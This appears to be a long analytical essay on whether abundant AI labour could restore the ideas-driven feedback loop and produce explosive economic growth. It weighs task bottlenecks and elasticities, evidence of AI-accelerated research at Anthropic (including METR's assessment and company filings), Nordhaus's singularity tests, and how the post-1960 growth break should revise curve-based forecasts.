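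The loop with people also stopped because parents chose to have fewer children. A loop with AI would depend on the choices of owners, who have a stronger financial incentive to add AI workers than parents have to raise more children. Parents in a rich country pay for a child's upbringing, but most of the economic benefit goes to the child and to other people, so higher incomes need not lead to more children. The owner of an AI worker receives what it earns, so someone has a reason to build another as long as it earns more than it costs.

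Owners might still prefer to spend their growing incomes. Trammell and Korinek find that, under the usual assumptions about preferences, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. If machines become ever better at making machines, the reward for putting off a purchase becomes so large that people will always put off some. The exception is if people care less and less about further consumption as they get richer, until no return would persuade them to save. That seems possible for individuals, but it would have to be true of nearly everyone who owned capital, since the few who kept investing would soon own most of it.

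A less obvious difference is who consumes the output. Farming societies could grow without anyone becoming richer, because twice as many people ate twice as much of the same food. If AI workers multiply while the human population stays about the same, any output that owners do not reinvest goes to the same number of people, who must each consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this may make explosive growth harder to reach, especially if AI does little to speed up research, because people may want better things and not just more of the same. They reply that output has plenty of room to grow before this matters, since giving everyone the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply it many times over without any new technology.

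The number of AI workers and their wages might follow the pattern Malthus described. In Hanson's model, their numbers grow as fast as demand for labour allows, until each one earns only enough to repay the cost of making it. As that cost falls, so does the wage. Human workers who compete with them could end up earning less than it costs to live, although people as a group could still become much richer if they kept their share of the capital. An AI economy would then resemble the farming era in its population growth as well as its ideas feedback loop, because in both cases the number of workers rises until it has used up the gains from new technology.

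The evidence for the old loop is stronger. It includes thousands of years of population estimates, though poor ones, and a comparison of isolated regions, while nobody has yet observed a whole economy in which AI workers could replace people. The historical record can make it more plausible that growth accelerates when labour can be accumulated, but it cannot show that AI systems will be good enough to count as labour. Erdil and Besiroglu would still find the basic argument persuasive if population and ideas turned out not to explain past growth, because it follows from standard models of modern growth once machines can do people's jobs.

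## What could hold growth down even with abundant AI labour?

The case for renewed acceleration depends on the assumptions that AI systems can do nearly all work and that nothing else will run short once they are plentiful. Either assumption could be wrong, even if falling fertility ended the old feedback in which higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas.

### Essential tasks that stay slow

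In 1967 the economist William Baumol noticed that when productivity rises quickly in one industry and slowly in another, the slow industry takes up a growing share of the economy. Food and manufactured goods became cheap, so people now spend more of their money on services such as education, where an hour's work achieves little more than it used to. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that if productivity rises slowly in some essential task, that task limits growth however good machines become at everything else.

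How much a slow task matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people use more of one thing in place of another when its relative price falls. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% fall in relative price leads them to use about 2% more of the cheaper thing relative to the other. If it is 0.5, they use about 0.5% more, so the cheaper thing takes a smaller share of their spending. If it is 1, the shares stay the same. Engines and wheels have a very low elasticity, because extra engines are no use to a carmaker that has run out of wheels.

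Suppose the elasticity between tasks is one half, and AI can do tasks that account for 90% of spending. Output then follows this equation:

1/Y = 0.9/X + 0.1/H

Y is output, X is the amount of work done on the AI tasks, and H is the amount done on the rest. All three start at 1. As X grows, 0.9/X shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 10 times H. If H stays at 1, output can rise at most tenfold, however many AI workers there are. A hundredfold increase in X is enough to make output about nine times as large.

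But a ceiling on the level of output still allows a burst of growth. If output rose tenfold over ten years, growth would average 26% a year, and over twenty years it would average 12%. It would average more than 30% only if the whole rise took less than nine years. Once output reached the ceiling, growth would fall back to the rate at which the remaining tasks improve.

Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold rise from the same assumptions because they let workers change jobs. If AI frees nine-tenths of the workforce and those workers all move to the remaining tasks, ten times as many people do them, so H rises to 10 as well. That is an upper limit, since many of those workers would lack the skills for the remaining tasks, but keeping H at 1 is too pessimistic.

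| Elasticity | Ceiling if workers stay put | Yearly growth if reached in 10 years | In 20 years | Ceiling if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 10% | 5% | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 26% | 12% | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 215 times | 71% | 31% | 2,150 times |

The strength of the objection therefore depends heavily on the elasticity between tasks, and economists disagree about its value. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3, which one survey of the literature gives as the average elasticity between capital and labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite another survey, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Jones and Tonetti argue that such figures overstate the elasticity between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on the same tasks and also give them new ones, and the estimates capture both responses.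 This argument is fair, but an elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes may not hold if most tasks become almost free.

Data since 1960 provide some direct evidence of bottlenecks. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3.0% recently. If the elasticity of substitution between computers and other inputs were above 1, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper. This is stronger evidence for bottlenecks than flat growth is, because it doesn't depend on any theory of population.

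### How long could weak links delay an acceleration?

Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. They first used this idea to explain past growth. In their model, people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several US industries and in private business as a whole, and to estimate the share that machines did in each decade. For private business, the estimated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

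They estimate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. But better machines add little to growth if they keep doing the same tasks. The model implies that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. Most of that growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines.

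These estimates are uncertain. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT judged, the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. If the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth is 57% instead of 87%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave a month before this draft, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

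Jones and Tonetti then let new ideas improve the machines, which leads to more automation and in turn more ideas. They simulate two futures.

| | AI continues the pattern of private business | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
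| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but not before 2100 | infinite income shortly before 2060 |

In the simulation based on private business, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. But this simulation assumes that AI takes over tasks no faster than earlier machines did, so it is of little use for predicting growth when AI labour is abundant. The simulation based on computers is closer to that case, and in it weak links delay the growth explosion by a few decades but don't prevent it.

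Jones and Tonetti also varied the share of tasks that machines can never do. If that share is 3%, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve, but if it is zero, growth can explode. Yet in the simulation based on private business, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years. If that can happen, we cannot tell from the steady growth since 1960 which path lies ahead.

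Even the long-run growth rate is uncertain when machines take over ever more tasks but never quite all of them. It depends on how strongly ideas and investment reinforce each other, a measure that the two economists put at 0.95 for private business. If the measure is above 1, growth explodes. At 0.95, growth instead climbs extremely slowly towards 19% a year, and at 0.90 the long-run rate is only 9%. Nobody can measure the returns to ideas precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

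Coey thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and the much larger ones from AI companies (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026). According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones expects AI to keep improving very quickly but add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a version of the fastest simulation in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor instead expects at least 30% by then, because he expects automation to come sooner than the simulation assumes. This disagreement is mostly about what AI will be able to do, and growth statistics from before AI can't settle it.

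### Why did past automation leave growth flat?

Machines have been taking over work for two centuries. Aghion and colleagues note that the fastest computer of 2016 could do about 10^11 times as many calculations a second as one from 1943, yet economic growth did not speed up and may have slowed. Electricity, cars and aircraft also did not raise growth in the most advanced economies above its usual 2% a year.

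This is puzzling in a simple model with an elasticity of 1, where more automation should mean faster growth and a larger share of income for the owners of machines. Aghion and colleagues show that with an elasticity below 1, automation can produce steady growth. Suppose the elasticity is one half and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. As people crowd into fewer tasks, the output of those tasks rises, and income per person eventually grows by 2% a year. The owners' share of income levels off well below 100%, even though machines end up doing almost all tasks.

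So a bottleneck account predicts what happened in the century after 1900, when automation and research spending rose while frontier growth stayed flat. This is evidence for the account, but not strong evidence, because the demographic explanation also predicts flat growth. The bottleneck prediction also holds exactly only if automation is the only kind of technical progress. When Aghion and colleagues let the machines improve too, growth or the share of income going to capital owners generally rises over time.

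The bottleneck account also doesn't easily explain the nineteenth century, when mechanisation went along with faster growth even though there were slow, essential tasks then too. If the account is right, something must have made those tasks matter more after 1900. One possibility is that farming and manufacturing, which machines could improve most, had by then become a smaller part of the economy.

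Defenders of the AI forecasts reply that full automation differs in kind from partial automation. As long as people must do some of the tasks, the number of people limits output. Once machines can do every task, including building more machines, that limit disappears. The equation from the example above shows how abruptly growth could speed up. If AI makes another 1% of all tasks unlimited each year, output only doubles in the first fifty years, growing by an average of 1.4% a year. In the nine years it takes the unlimited share to rise from 90% to 99%, output grows tenfold, or 29% a year.

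Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that gradual automation would still end in a burst of growth, because automating the last tasks is worth far more than automating the first. We would expect to see a century of steady growth rates before such a burst, but also if the last tasks are never automated. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building, may need people for decades.

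### Can automated research get round the bottlenecks?

Research consists of many tasks too, and machines already do some of them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Such examples can become outdated quickly, since AI could also learn to choose what to test.

Aghion and colleagues find that if machines take over some research tasks and then stop, the flow of ideas jumps but long-run growth usually stays the same. If machines instead keep taking over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, long-run growth rises. If that share were 2% and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one half, a fixed number of researchers would do as much work as a team growing by 4% a year, close to the 4.3% at which US research effort grew. Automation at this pace could replace the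 growth in researchers and keep productivity rising at about its old rate, but it would not accelerate growth.

Even fully automating research may not be enough to accelerate growth if production still needs people, especially if production has weak links. In the earlier example, once the AI tasks have grown a hundredfold, doubling them again raises output by only 4%. To make much difference, new ideas would have to improve the remaining human tasks or allow machines to do them. Davidson expects AI researchers to find ways to automate those tasks.

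AI could also change how quickly research gets harder. Research gets harder partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything new, and an AI system might absorb far more of that knowledge than a person can. But some of the difficulty comes from the problems themselves. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond, where a better fisherman does not increase the number of fish.

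They also describe a less obvious obstacle involving incentives. Suppose machines do the first stage of each invention almost instantly, but people must do the second. New products would then replace one another so fast that nobody could earn much from any of them. Firms would stop paying for the human stage, and growth could slow. Patents or public funding might fix this, so it seems less serious than a shortage of ideas.

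Experiments limit how much AI can speed up research, because some steps take time however intelligent the researcher is. If a study takes nine months of analysis and one month of waiting for cells to grow, AI can make it at most ten times as fast. A laboratory can run many such studies at once, but this doesn't help when each study depends on the results of the last.

The post-1960 record fits these limits fairly well. Computers took over calculation, literature searches and much of gene sequencing without speeding up frontier growth. This is good evidence that partly automating research does not accelerate growth by itself. The strongest forecasts rely on fully automating both research and production. No economy has yet done this, so the record cannot show whether it would accelerate growth.

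### Physical and social limits

An economy that grew by 30% a year would need to build mines, power stations and factories at an unprecedented rate. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must limit growth eventually, but argue that the limits are far away. They calculate that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that cities and other built-up land cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow a hundredfold even without using resources more efficiently. They say this leaves room for explosive growth if the rise takes twenty years or less. But a hundredfold rise over twenty years averages 26% a year, so it would have to take less than eighteen years to meet their 30% threshold for explosive growth.

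Enough sunlight and land does not guarantee fast construction, so the two researchers also make a rougher estimate from history. The growth rate has risen about thirtyfold since the farming era, and in that time one major bottleneck appeared, when population stopped responding to output. A simple rule for rare events gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. This is one of the few arguments that use the break directly as evidence against explosive growth. But it rests on a single event, and the researchers put the actual risk well below 40%.

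Governments could also hold growth back by restricting the training of large AI systems or requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. The biggest training runs use so much computing power that officials could find them fairly easily, but better software lowers the amount needed over time, which would make training harder to detect. Erdil and Besiroglu compare such restrictions with Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery, but smugglers took both abroad, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

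That precedent shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading between countries. It is less relevant to domestic rules that keep people in particular jobs. Those rules could last much longer, and they may already have slowed growth. Fort and colleagues found that patenting continued while growth slowed, which is consistent with this explanation but also with several others.

People may also want some work done by other people. Chess programs beat every human player, but audiences still pay to watch human champions. If a quarter of tasks had to stay human for this reason and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one third, output could still rise eightfold if freed workers moved into those tasks. Spread over ten years, that is growth of 23% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think 5–10% of tasks and an elasticity of 0.7 are more realistic, which would allow output to rise more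 than a thousandfold. The growth in spending on services since 1960 is poor evidence of a lasting preference for human service, because for most of that time no machine could do the work.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth if AI could do almost all work. The last column of the table compares each objection with the record since 1960.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Support from the record since 1960 |
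|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | some |
| Shortage of land, energy or capital | 10–33% | weak |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | good for earlier machines |
| AI systems are too unreliable to work alone | 10–33% | none |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | weak, since known errors are small |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | good |
| People prefer human service | 1–10% | unclear |
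| Earlier technologies did not speed growth up | 1–10% | good |
| Laws of physics | 1–10% | none |

Three of the objections have good support in the record, but the two researchers rate two of these among the lowest. They do not dispute the record. They think AI able to replace workers would differ from every earlier technology, because investment could then increase the supply of labour.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do almost all work by then. That is higher than their ratings of the nine objections might suggest. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, depending on where each objection's probability falls within its rated range. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections are correlated. For example, a low elasticity would strengthen several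 of them, and very capable AI would find ways round several. This is plausible, but the overall estimate then depends on a judgement about how the objections are related, which nobody has measured.

### Thorstad's case against a singularity

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind a singularity, in which AI systems improve themselves until they are many times more intelligent than any person, lack support. Thorstad considers the claim that this will happen extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence, and finds the best-known philosophical arguments for it too weak. They either generalise from a single moment in the history of computing or describe ways AI might improve without showing that the improvement would last.

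Some of Thorstad's reasons for doubt are familiar from economics, including research getting harder, physical limits and bottlenecks. Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess, weather prediction and protein folding. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

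Thorstad also uses the failure of the 1960 population curve as a warning. That failure is strong evidence against extending a curve without considering what drives it, but weaker evidence against forecasts based on AI labour, which include a reason for growth to accelerate again. Those forecasts still depend on that reason holding while the economy grows many times over.

Thorstad does not claim to have refuted the economic forecasts. In a discussion below Harris (2024, *Summary*), Jaime Sevilla objected that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth once output can buy AI workers, even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Thorstad replied that the paper was about machine intelligence, not the economy, and that growth ten times as fast as today's is a different claim from growth that keeps accelerating. Weak links could rule out lasting acceleration but still allow a decade or two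 of extremely fast growth.

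## What would show that the feedback is returning, and is it visible yet?

If AI is restoring the ideas feedback loop, the first signs should appear inside AI companies, years before world output changes. As of late 2026, world growth has not picked up, but there is fairly good evidence that AI has sped up research at one company. Spending on AI hardware is also enormous, though much of it depends on expected future earnings.

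Each step of a restored loop needs its own measure, and each has a lookalike.

| Step | What would show it | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does research | AI completes more research tasks without help | more code but no more discoveries |
| Research speeds up | faster progress for the same growth in staff and computing power | a bigger budget |
| Output rises | faster productivity growth in firms that use AI | a boom in building data centres |
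| Output pays for more AI labour | AI's own earnings pay for new AI capacity | investors pay in advance |

The research measures should change first, since a laboratory can use a new model as soon as it is trained. Productivity elsewhere should follow more slowly, because other firms have to learn what the models are good for. Investment can change at any time, because investors can pay for AI labour years before it earns anything. In farming societies, by contrast, population growth had to follow output, because people needed the food first.

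A single rise in any of these measures would not be enough to show that the feedback has returned, because the feedback would make growth rates keep rising. US productivity growth, for example, recovered from 1996 to 2004 but then slowed again.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final journal version 2021) is the best-known earlier attempt to look for such signs. In it, the economist William Nordhaus used US data up to about 2014 to examine whether computers, software and other "information capital" were on course to push growth above 20% a year, his definition of the singularity.

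In Nordhaus's model, growth rises without limit if the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour is above 1. But in one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth takes off only after about 70 years.

| Sign of acceleration | US record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share on goods whose prices fall fastest | the share fell slightly | negative |
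| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | close to 1 | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | weakly positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | the ratio fell slowly | negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | rose, mainly through intellectual property such as software | weakly positive |
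| Hidden gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | no broad rise | negative |

Even the positive results implied that rapid growth was far off. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of income. Nordhaus calculated that if the trend since 2000 continued, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

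These seven tests are useful for the later steps of the loop, but they don't measure the first, whether machines are speeding up research, because Nordhaus took the improvement of computers as given. The data also come from a time when computers helped people with their work and seldom replaced them. That matters because, as Nordhaus saw, replacing one of two pilots doubles the productivity of the one who remains, but replacing both removes the limit on productivity.

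### Is AI speeding up research?

AI certainly does a lot of the work. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, says that the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it was adding to its software as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Code is a poor measure of research, though. If programming used to take half of a team's time and the other half is still necessary, writing code instantly can at most double what the team achieves. In the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, one contributor reported that faster coding let a team test more product ideas but that good ones turned up about as often as before. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made a similar objection in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He thought the share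 of code written by AI showed that AI was helpful but did not amount to "a great leap."

Better evidence comes from the pace of progress itself. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team worked inside the company for eleven weeks, interviewing staff and examining internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main numbers:

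| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 times the earlier pace; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Trend in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Trend when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | perhaps 80% |

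METR was confident that faster growth in training hardware, the most obvious alternative explanation, had not caused the change. But AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. METR also had doubts about the index, because models now get nearly everything right on many of its benchmarks and a high score may not carry over to messier work.

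Outsiders can't check whether AI caused the faster progress, which is the most important step in the argument. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure, which METR itself considers very uncertain.

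The speed-up is also harder to see in the models Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have seen one jump on an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Some specialists had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

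### How much extra research labour does a doubling take?

Cotra's (2026) rough estimate, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is far more than double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the search for algorithms, that search has to go two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If this computing power matters as much as their labour, and AI speeds up only the labour, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate of the speedup needed to about ten times.

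Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small.

By Cotra's numbers, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress, and AI's help must keep growing to sustain that pace. The next year or two should therefore help show whether the feedback is returning. If progress continues at twice the old pace, AI's growing help is roughly offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If it rises to three or four times the old pace without a matching rise in computing power, the feedback is probably outweighing that difficulty. A fall back towards the old pace would suggest a one-time gain, as Aghion and colleagues'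 model predicts when machines take over some research tasks and then no more. METR's comparison of two periods cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its initial public offering, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, automation is a plausible cause of much of the difference, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

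Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not claim to have observed the doubling in its current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The filing does not identify the future models or give a date.

The dispute over whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold shows that the exact number matters little. In August Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR got a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, but that most of the researchers involved still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The uncertainty range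 runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can tell whether the true speed-up was above or below 2.

Acting on expectations makes sense for a safety rule, because benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But the announcement adds little to METR's assessment as evidence for the feedback loop. It is a forecast by the company with the most information, but the company has kept much of that information private and was about to sell shares.

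### Has output responded?

World output has not accelerated. The IMF's projections for 2026 and 2027 are close to the average since 1973, and the 0.4-point difference between them is well within the usual variation.

US productivity would be a more sensitive measure, since American firms adopted AI early and catch-up growth in poorer countries does not affect it. But a good year or two would be weak evidence, because productivity usually rises when firms produce more with the staff they already have. Building data centres also counts as output, so if investment worth 0.5% of world output doubled in a year, growth would be half a point higher that year even if none of the new data centres were used.

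AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than economic output. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Todd points out that this combined growth rate can rise even if no company's growth speeds up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. Hanson's growth modes produce acceleration in the same way, without any feedback from output to ideas.

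Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its revenue rose about 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $11.6 billion, and then 1.5-fold in the third, to $17.0 billion. At the third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, or roughly 0.06% of world output. AI may be worth more to customers than they pay for it, since competition from free models keeps prices down. But even if it were worth ten times what they pay, it would hardly show in world growth.

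### Who is paying for more AI labour?

The four largest cloud companies were on course to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 0.5% of world output, and would be about 2% of US output if they spent it all there. It is nearly ten times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Much of the money comes from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, so the total does not show that AI revenue is funding the expansion.

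Anthropic's accounts separate what customers pay from what investors provide. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the original filing, reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic more than ten times its revenue in 2023, 160% of its revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, customers' payments more than covered the cost of computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the period at $3.9 billion. Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it.

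AI systems earned money that paid for more AI systems, which is what the last step of the loop should look like on a small scale. But this evidence covers only one company, and part of its revenue comes from customers who may be spending investors' money or trying AI out before they know whether it pays.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it earns. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has committed $895.4 billion to future computing, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Buying extra capacity at short notice had already turned a second-quarter operating profit into a third-quarter loss. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before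 costs. Investors would be buying them mainly for what Anthropic might earn later.

The commitments overlap with the cloud companies' spending, so adding them together would count some of the money twice. Anthropic has promised Google and Amazon more than $100 billion each, and cloud companies build data centres partly because of such promises. If AI earnings disappoint, both the commitments and the spending could shrink. The share of new capacity that AI earnings could pay for is therefore a better sign of the feedback than total investment.

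### How long could world output stay quiet?

A fast-growing industry hardly affects total growth while it is small. As Nordhaus says of computing, the economy "does not run on bits alone". If AI services start at 0.1% of world output and double every year at constant prices, while everything else grows at 3%, total growth in the first year is about 3.1%.

| Year | AI's share of output at the end of the year | World growth during the year |
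|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 9% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 43% | 30% |

This example is an illustration, not a forecast, because no industry is certain to double ten times in a row. For the first three years, the extra growth is smaller than the gap between the IMF's projections for 2026 and 2027. By year five it would be hard to miss. The example also shows why Nordhaus's dates are unreliable. A straight line through the first three years would put AI's share at 43% in about two centuries, but in the example the share reaches 43% by year ten.

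If the price of AI services instead halves each time their quantity doubles, their share of spending stays at 0.1%, and they add only about 0.1 percentage points to growth each year, however long the doubling continues. Computers have behaved more like this, which fits the view that slower tasks hold growth down. AI's share of total spending is therefore worth watching long before growth changes.

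Slow adoption could lengthen the quiet period. An early reader of Nordhaus's paper pointed out that businesses took years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity. AI might spread faster, since it needs less new machinery in offices, but firms still have to reorganise work around it.

Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence against the claim that AI labour could restore the feedback. Stronger evidence could build up later, depending on when AI reaches certain abilities. If research at AI companies slows to its old pace by 2028 while AI does more and more of the work, the narrow loop inside AI research will look too weak to sustain itself. If AI's share of spending approaches a tenth and world growth is still about 3%, AI will probably be replacing other output more than adding to it. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a decade of ordinary growth after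 AI became able to do nearly all work, including physical work, at lower cost than people. A decade should be enough, because Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays in building new capacity reduce growth only a little.

If AI never becomes that capable, forecasts with dates will fail, but the claim about AI labour will remain untested. One version of the claim is also nearly impossible to test soon. US growth of 2% in the early 2030s would be strong evidence against Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, but it would fit their slower one, in which growth barely rises before 2075. If growth doesn't pick up in the 2030s, defenders could switch to the slower version, but they would then have to give up the forecast of explosive growth this century.

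## Which AI forecasts depend on the historical pattern, and how much should the break change them?

The break after 1960 should lower confidence most in forecasts that extend the historical growth curve, and hardly at all in forecasts that start from what AI systems can do. The table groups forecasts by what they are based on.

| What the forecast rests on | How it uses long-run history | What the break removes |
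|---|---|---|
| Extending the historical curve | as nearly all its evidence | the date, and the presumption that growth will speed up by itself |
| The ideas feedback loop | as evidence that growth speeds up when output can buy more labour | little if falling fertility caused the break, more if something else did |
| A sequence of growth modes | as a pattern of past jumps | almost nothing, since growth within a mode is steady |
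| Modern growth models in which machines replace workers | as optional support | nothing directly |
| Trends in AI capability | not at all | nothing |

Many forecasters use several of these arguments at once, so the break can weaken one part of a case and leave the rest standing.

### How far does the break push back the curve's date?

Roodman offered the hyperbola as an outside view, a forecast from past growth rates that ignores present circumstances, and did not presume that it should override other evidence. Taken at face value, his model predicts that growth will first exceed 30% a year in 2043 (the median, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065). But it also implies that the world economy should have been growing at about 7% a year in 2020, when the recent rate was 3% or a little more.

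That error matters a great deal because an acceleration is slowest at the start. In the long record, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled. At that pace, an economy growing at 7% a year passes 30% annual growth after five doublings, or about 30 years. An economy growing at 3.5% needs seven doublings, or about 65 years. The two extra doublings come first and take 35 years.

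The model starts too high because it treats the recent slow growth as bad luck with no lasting effect, so its forecasts return to the curve at once. Davidson built a variant that starts from the current growth rate instead. It splits history into periods in which output grew 1.6-fold, calculates the average growth rate in each, and divides each rate by the one before to get a list of multipliers. For example, growth rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 3% in five successive periods would give multipliers of 2, 2, 1.5 and 0.5.

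To project the next period, the model picks one of these multipliers at random and applies it to the current growth rate. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise growth from 3% to 4.5%. The new rate determines how long output takes to grow another 1.6-fold, and then the model picks again.

Over many repetitions, the median year for growth above 30% is 2082, with an 80% range of 2035 to 2870. The range is lopsided because a few low draws at the start reduce every later growth rate and make each period last longer. A few high draws have the opposite effect.

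This version gives a change in growth from 3000 BCE the same weight as one from the twentieth century. Davidson prefers to give older observations less weight, which moves the median to 2093 and leaves a 15% chance that growth never reaches 30%. There is still a 10% chance that it does so by 2036. The delay depends on how steeply the weights fall and on how the model divides up history:

| Weight of an observation from 1820, compared with one from 2000 | Delay to the median if output grows 1.6-fold in each period | Delay if output doubles in each period |
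|---|---|---|
| 74% | 4 years | 1 year |
| 53% (preferred) | 10 years | 4 years |
| 38% | 21 years | 10 years |
| 26% | 46 years | 19 years |
| 12% | 89 years | 29 years |
| 5% | 190 years | 34 years |

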